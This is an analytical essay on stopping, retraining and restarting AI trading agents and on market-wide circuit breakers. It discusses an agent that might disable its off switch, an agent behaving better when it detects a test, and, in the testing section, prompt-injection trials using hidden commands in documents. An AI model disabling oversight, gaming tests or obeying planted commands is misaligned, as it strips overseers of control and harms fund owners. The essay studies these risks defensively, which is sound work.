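*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, examines how to keep interruptions from distorting what a system learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and staff shut the robot down and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for an outside trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

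They call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a system has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning, the method that Dou and colleagues' simulated traders used, updates the value of an action with

new estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Here γ is a discount on future rewards, unrelated to the constant above. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that the system really takes next:

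new estimate = reward + γ × value of the actual next action

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Suppose the reward is zero, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and an interruption forces the system to take an action worth 2. Q-learning records 9, as if the interruption hadn't happened, while Sarsa records 1.8 and learns to avoid whatever led to the interruption. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which replaces the forced action with one drawn from its own uninterrupted policy.

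The proofs for these two methods assume a finite world in which the system can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action forever. A fund can't meet these conditions, because an agent that tries a ruinous trade may have no money left to try another. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of endless learning. To explore enough, the system must ignore some stop commands at random, though less often over time. On one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the system would still ignore about 11% of stops after 10,000 steps. A smaller constant lowers that figure, but no fund should accept a system designed to ignore any stops.

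The most serious objection for recalibration is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct. If the fund suspends a system because its objective is wrong, a safely interruptible system will resume with the same wrong objective because it learns nothing from the stop. They also say it is unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

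### Treating a stop as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes that the system should learn from being stopped. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot is designed to pursue what the person wants but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a trade has a 60% chance of being worth $1 million to the owners and a 40% chance of costing them $1 million. If the agent trades at once, the expected value is $0.2 million. If it asks someone who can tell good trades from bad, that person approves only the good ones, and the expected value is

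0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $0 = $0.6 million

The agent does better by asking the person before it acts, so it has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the agent is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

The incentive weakens if people make mistakes. In this example, if the person gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth

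0.6 × 0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × 0.4 × $1 million = $0.2 million

which is no better than acting alone. An agent that is 95% sure of its trade would rather act alone if the person is wrong more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also find a cost to making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it then chooses worse actions.

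The main objection is that a real trading system may lack the uncertainty that the result depends on. If its designers specify profit as the whole objective, it has no uncertainty about the objective for a stop to resolve. In that case, according to the paper, deferring is optimal only if the person never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states another assumption, that the person knows how good the action is and the robot doesn't. The fund's risk officer knows the mandate's purpose better than the agent does, but probably doesn't know next week's share prices. The model therefore fits stops for breaking the mandate much better than stops for losing money.

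Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Which interrupted data to train on

The two papers conflict on retraining. Orseau and Armstrong argue that a stop should not affect what the system learns, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a stop as evidence that the action was wrong. On the second view, a firm that ignores stops when retraining discards its most useful data.

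The conflict mostly disappears once the firm records why each stop happened. Stops caused by a drill, a supplier's outage or a market halt don't reflect the agent's choices, so the system shouldn't learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly distinguish a person pressing the switch from a lightning strike. A stop for a real deviation should stay in the training data, labelled with what was wrong.

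Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted period from the system's history is likely to bias it. Suppose a strategy gains $50,000 nine times in ten and loses $600,000 the other time, for an average loss of $15,000. If the risk officer stops the agent during each large loss and the firm deletes those periods, the strategy wins $50,000 every time in the remaining data. The firm can safely delete periods interrupted by randomly scheduled drills, because their timing doesn't depend on the strategy's results.

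The label should cover only the agent's own decisions, because profits that the fallback manager makes during a suspension are not evidence about the agent's policy. If labels come only from stops, the system also learns what the officer notices. Reviewers can reduce that risk by checking and labeling a random sample of the decisions that nobody stopped.

The hypothetical fund's agent has fixed weights, so a suspension won't retrain it, but its stored notes about the suspension can still affect what it does. If the notes record that the officer stopped it after four bank purchases in a morning, the agent will take that into account in its next decision. Before the agent restarts, staff should review the notes and replace that entry with the rule behind the stop, such as a limit on total exposure to banks.

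### Returning authority in stages

After diagnosis and correction, the firm can give the agent its authority back in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides on saved situations, including the one that went wrong | Whether the correction removed the known fault | How the agent handles anything new |
| Live decisions without execution | Sees live data, but its orders go to a simulator | Whether it keeps to the mandate in today's market | What its own trades do to prices |
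| Small capital with approval | Trades a small part of the fund after a person agrees | Whether orders, fills and records work with real brokers | How it behaves without a reviewer |
| Wider limits | Trades alone under low ceilings, which then rise | Whether good behaviour continues as its authority grows | Rare events that haven't happened yet |

In its draft, the FSB prefers performance thresholds that a firm sets before it sees the results. Each stage therefore needs a written pass mark, and the people who approve a restart should agree to it in advance. Otherwise the trading team may exclude a week because its results were disappointing.

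During the stage without execution, the firm can run the recalibrated agent beside its previous version and a simple rule, alternatives of the kind the draft calls challengers. The draft describes a large international bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business against the simpler model already in use. The new model didn't consistently do better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in practice, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. A fund should be equally willing to conclude that its fallback is good enough. It can also return authority for only some tasks, as the draft suggests limiting a model to lower-risk uses until concerns ease.

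The third stage needs the most staff. The hypothetical fund could give the agent $25 million, or 5% of its assets, and cap it at ten proposals a day, which would take 100 minutes to review. The firm should judge the agent by its proposals rather than by the approved trades, because proposing a forbidden order is a failure even if a reviewer rejects it and the fund avoids a loss.

Here is a possible schedule for the fund after a serious deviation. Replay takes two trading days, and 300 decisions without execution take eight. Another 300 proposals with approval take 30 days. The agent then trades alone for eight days with both of its approval ceilings at half their normal level, $2.5 million for each order and $12.5 million a day, before the full limits return. That comes to 48 trading days. If the fund earned nothing above cash in that time, it would give up

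$25 million × 48 ÷ 252 ≈ $4.8 million

in expected gains. The true cost should be lower, because the fund keeps its existing holdings and the agent regains much of its authority near the end. It is still too much to pay for a price feed that failed for an hour. After a fault like that, a replay with the repaired feed and a day without execution would be enough.

### Why profits can't justify the return

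A board will want to know whether the recalibrated agent makes money. It can't find out in 48 days, or in any period it would be willing to wait. To tell a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero, with a 5% chance of passing an agent that has no edge and an 80% chance of passing one that has, the number of years needed is

((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 24.7

or about 25. The 16 years mentioned earlier give a t-statistic of 2 only on average, so a good agent would miss that mark about half the time. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) gives 43 years for the same Sharpe ratio, because it demands 99.9% confidence. Even these figures assume that each period's return is independent of the last. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) provides tables of the minimum Sharpe ratio needed for a significant result, which depends on the length of the record and on how strongly returns are correlated over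 time.

Over the eight days of the second stage, a healthy agent should gain about $0.8 million, with a standard deviation of $8.9 million. It has a 46% chance of doing worse than cash. A board that required a profit in that period would reject nearly half of healthy agents and accept half of agents with no edge.

### What 300 clean decisions show

Evidence about compliance builds up much faster, because every decision either keeps to the mandate or doesn't. If the agent breaches it with probability p and decisions are independent, the chance of 300 clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

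p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So after 300 decisions without a breach, about eight trading days for the fund, the firm can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the number of decisions gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

That is far more than eight days of profits could establish, but at about 10,000 decisions a year, a 1% breach rate would still allow 100 breaches. That may be acceptable for minor breaches that the gateway blocks anyway. To show with the same confidence that the agent commits no more than one breach a year, the firm would need about 30,000 clean decisions, or three years of trading.

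The firm also has to count failed attempts. An agent that breaches its mandate 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the test. If staff make a small change and restart the test after each failure, and none of the changes helps, the agent has about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Accepting that pass would be the same mistake as trying settings until one looks good. The firm should limit the number of attempts and report all of them to the board.

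Decisions are also rarely independent. The agent makes 40 a day with the same instructions, the same positions and much of the same news, so whatever causes one breach may cause several. Suppose the correlation between breaches on the same day is 0.1. A standard adjustment divides the number of decisions by

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9

which turns 300 decisions into about 61 and raises the upper limit on the breach rate to nearly 5%. In the worst case, the agent behaves well all day on some days and badly all day on others. The firm then has only eight observations, and up to 31% of days could be bad ones. Spreading the test over more days, with fewer decisions on each, gives better evidence for the same amount of review.

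### Testing for rare faults on purpose

Waiting won't reveal faults that need an unusual trigger. If someone plants hidden text where the agent will read it about once a year, the chance that the agent reads it during an eight-day test is 3%. The agent could pass with a perfect record and still obey the next hidden text it reads.

The firm therefore has to create these events itself. In replay, and again with live data but no execution, it can give the agent:

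- documents with hidden commands, worded in many different ways
- a price feed that has frozen but still shows the current time
- a private message about a merger, followed by a question about why the agent traded
- a trading halt halfway through a linked trade
- a chance to use an account that isn't on its approved list

Whoever repairs the agent should see only some of these tests. If they see them all, they can keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes each one, and the results will no longer predict how it handles a new test.

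The test should also simulate fills and delays so that the agent's orders appear to go to a real market, because an agent that can distinguish a test from live trading may behave better in the test.

If the agent ignores the hidden commands in all 60 test documents, and the documents are independent, the firm can be 95% confident that such an attack works less than about 5% of the time. But at a 5% success rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and a clever attacker will use wording that the firm never thought of. The gateway's hard blocks and the ban on transfers out of the fund should therefore stay unchanged when the agent gets its full authority back.

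## When many systems are stopped at once

The invented fund's limits and restart tests protect its owners from its own agent, but they don't account for other funds. Even when every system is working as intended, many funds that hold similar shares may stop buying or start selling after a similar loss. Each fund's precaution then pushes prices down for the rest, and the lower prices set off more triggers.

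### Ten funds with the same limit

Suppose ten funds each hold $500 million of the same shares, have no debt and are at their peak values. When a fund's drawdown reaches its limit, it sells half its shares, once. Each sale lowers prices by 1% of their starting level. Bad news then lowers prices by 10%.

In the first version, the limits are staggered at 10%, 12%, 14% and so on up to 28%. The first fund's sale takes the total fall to 11%, which is short of the next limit, so the selling stops. In the second version, all ten funds have a limit of 10%, and they all sell.

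| Limits | Funds that sell | Total fall in prices | Combined loss of the ten funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | $500 million |
| Staggered, two points apart | 1 | 11% | $549 million |
| Identical, at 10% | 10 | 20% | $875 million |

With identical limits, the funds sell at an average price 15% below the peak. If prices later recover to 10% below the peak, each fund is $12.5 million worse off than if it had held its shares.

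Staggering works here only because the gap between limits is larger than the effect of one sale. If each sale lowered prices by two points, the first sale would bring the total fall to 12%, the second fund would then sell, and so on until all ten had sold and prices were down 30%. The staggered limits would still slow the fall, giving buyers time to arrive.

Adding up the sales like this may overstate the fall. The square-root estimate used earlier implies that ten equal sales at once move prices only √10, or about 3.2, times as far as one, for a total fall of about 13%. But that assumes normal trading volume. If suspended agents stop buying and volume halves, the same formula implies that any given sale moves prices 41% further. So even a fund that only blocks its agent's purchases makes other funds' sales push prices down slightly more.

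The ten funds could run ten different AI models and get the same result, because the sales come from shared holdings and a shared limit. A regulator who only counted how many funds rent the same model would miss this risk. Identical limits can easily arise by accident, since 10% is a round number and a software vendor may give every customer the same default. A board can reduce its contribution to simultaneous selling by setting its own limit and by having a drawdown trigger a review rather than a sale.

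### Whether AI systems react alike

Whether AI investors all withdraw from a fund at once seems to depend on the kind of system. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw. Those that used Q-learning all withdrew, even when economic conditions were strong and gave them no reason to. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a program gives up on an option after a bad result. This is much the same bias as over-pruning among the colluding traders. Investors that used language models never withdrew in strong conditions, but were unpredictable in middling ones.

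*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models' trading strategies varied less than people's and relied more on fundamentals, and that the models didn't produce large bubbles. These findings are more reassuring about bubbles than about crashes, because traders with similar strategies are less likely to buy what the others are selling.

Funds with similar strategies can cause trouble without AI, as the quantitative funds did in August 2007. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes a more recent case. Hedge funds were using borrowed money to pursue similar trades in several countries' government bonds, and market intelligence suggests that they contributed to a rise in French yields when they cut their positions. Spillovers to other markets were limited.

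For AI agents, this danger is still mostly a forecast. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of UK financial firms in which 46% of those answering in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses, so that 2% is about two firms. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far.

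### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of many automated systems stopping together involved conventional algorithms. US regulators described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

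The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Standing orders to buy them shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too fast, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. Some firms then resumed, while others traded less or withdrew. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier.

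Each firm's pause was sensible on its own. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may matter little, but that a liquidity crisis can develop when many withdraw together.

The five-second halt may have caused the recovery. The timing fits, and the large seller's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose, so the rebound didn't depend on that seller stopping. But we can't tell from one episode what would have happened without the halt.

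### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading when a share index falls by a set amount. China introduced one on 4 January 2016, tied to the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5% move in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

Both thresholds tripped on the first day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about 13 minutes of the open and, after the halt, reached 7% in another minute or two of trading. That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism, which had been in force for four trading days.

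Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. Someone who had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once when the index is down 6% and the market closes at 7%. If enough people do this, their selling triggers the halt. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result with a newer model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

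The evidence from real markets is mixed. In Taiwan, where each share had a daily price limit, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in US shares triggered a halt of the whole market. Shares never fell as far as the next threshold, 13%, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market.

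The evidence from China is also inconclusive. The rapid fall from 5% to 7% down on 7 January is what the theory predicts. But the Shanghai Composite, a broader index, fell 5.3% on 11 January and 6.4% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. A rush to sell seems most likely when the next threshold is close and the halt is long. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market until the next day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and each triggers a 15-minute halt.

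The same logic applies to funds' private limits. If traders learn that ten funds will sell at a 10% drawdown, they have a reason to sell at 9%.

### What Sarah Breeden said in June 2026

On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a kill switch for a whole market. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted. Regulators therefore have to consider whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its own models well.

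She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She relied on the same FMSB review as the FSB, so the two statements don't independently confirm each other.

Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything that agents do. For example, the steepest part of the fall in futures during the flash crash lasted four and a half minutes, less than half the time the invented fund allows for one review. In a crash, reviewers at every fund would also face a queue at the same time.

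She tentatively suggested that simulations could explore market-wide guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", for use if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. Another idea was to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. This would be awkward for pooled money, because an agent that kept buying to steady the market might do so at the expense of the fund's owners, to whom the manager owes its duty.

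The simulations are part of a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS announced the project on 4 June (*Project Logos*, 2026). Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS poster, the project will also look for what drives correlated behaviour, test whether that behaviour amplifies stress and explore possible interventions. The project had published no results by late November, when Business Quarter described it as still in progress.

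Other officials have since voiced similar worries. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr named herd-like behaviour among the risks of AI in trading (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). Both warnings are informed, but neither adds new measurements.

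### Circuit breakers with more steps

*Distributional AGI Safety*, quoted earlier on independent layers of protection, proposes a more gradual circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it for closed markets in which AI agents trade services with each other.

| | US shares | China, January 2016 | Proposal for agent markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trips it | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | The CSI 300 moves 5% or 7% | Volatility, a surge in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources |
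| Mildest step | 15-minute halt | 15-minute halt | Higher costs or slower access for the fastest agents |
| Harshest step | Closure for the day | Closure for the day | A pause of all non-essential agent activity |
| Restart | After a set time | After a set time | After the anomaly has a diagnosis and, if necessary, is under control |
| Who must stop | Everyone | Everyone | Agents in that market |

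The milder steps are attractive because a fault in one group of agents needn't close the market for everyone. Monitoring several warning signs is better than relying on one, since a surge in transactions may appear before prices fall. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents to stop them from gaming it. That might also weaken a magnet effect, although a stock exchange would find it hard to keep its rules secret from its traders.

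The restart rule is less suitable for pooled money. A stock market can't stay shut until somebody has diagnosed the problem, because owners may need their money and diagnosis can be slow. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, and five years to charge a trader in London with contributing to it through fake orders. Any version for securities would need a time limit. Nobody has tested the proposal in a real market.

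### Halting everyone or only the AI systems

If AI agents seem to be causing a crash, stopping only them seems fairer than stopping everyone, but it first requires knowing which orders are theirs. European rules already require trading firms to know which algorithm is behind an order, but this doesn't reliably show whether an agent chose the trade. The algorithm may be a fixed formula, and a person may approve every trade that an agent proposes. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with industry and AI laboratories on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority. Tomašev and colleagues would go further by tying the cryptographic identity of each agent, including those that other agents helped create, to a verified legal owner.

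The second problem, which even perfect labels wouldn't solve, is that AI systems buy as well as sell. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70% of share trading in major markets. That seems high unless it includes simpler algorithms. But if a halt removed 65% of trading volume, the square-root estimate implies that any remaining sale would cost about 70% more. Halting only AI systems would then mean deliberately recreating what happened to individual shares in May 2010, when many firms withdrew and the rest kept trading. The futures market, by contrast, recovered after a pause that applied to everyone.

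A third problem is that firms can evade the halt. A fund whose orders carry no AI label can sell while its rivals are frozen, so every firm has a reason to describe its system as something else or to have a person click to submit its orders. Agents could also move to a market the halt doesn't cover. Traders can do the same when one exchange halts everyone, but that kind of halt gives them no reason to lie about what kind of trader they are.

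An order to stop only faulty AI would also require someone to find evidence of a fault and decide within minutes. Existing circuit breakers are automatic, so nobody has to argue about causes while prices fall. The Bank of England's usual approach is much slower and suits a risk that grows over months. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators.

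A short, automatic halt for everyone therefore looks like the better first response. When the market reopens, regulators could cap how fast the AI agents they can identify may sell, while still letting them buy. The cap would need an expiry date, and regulators would need to set out its terms before a crash.
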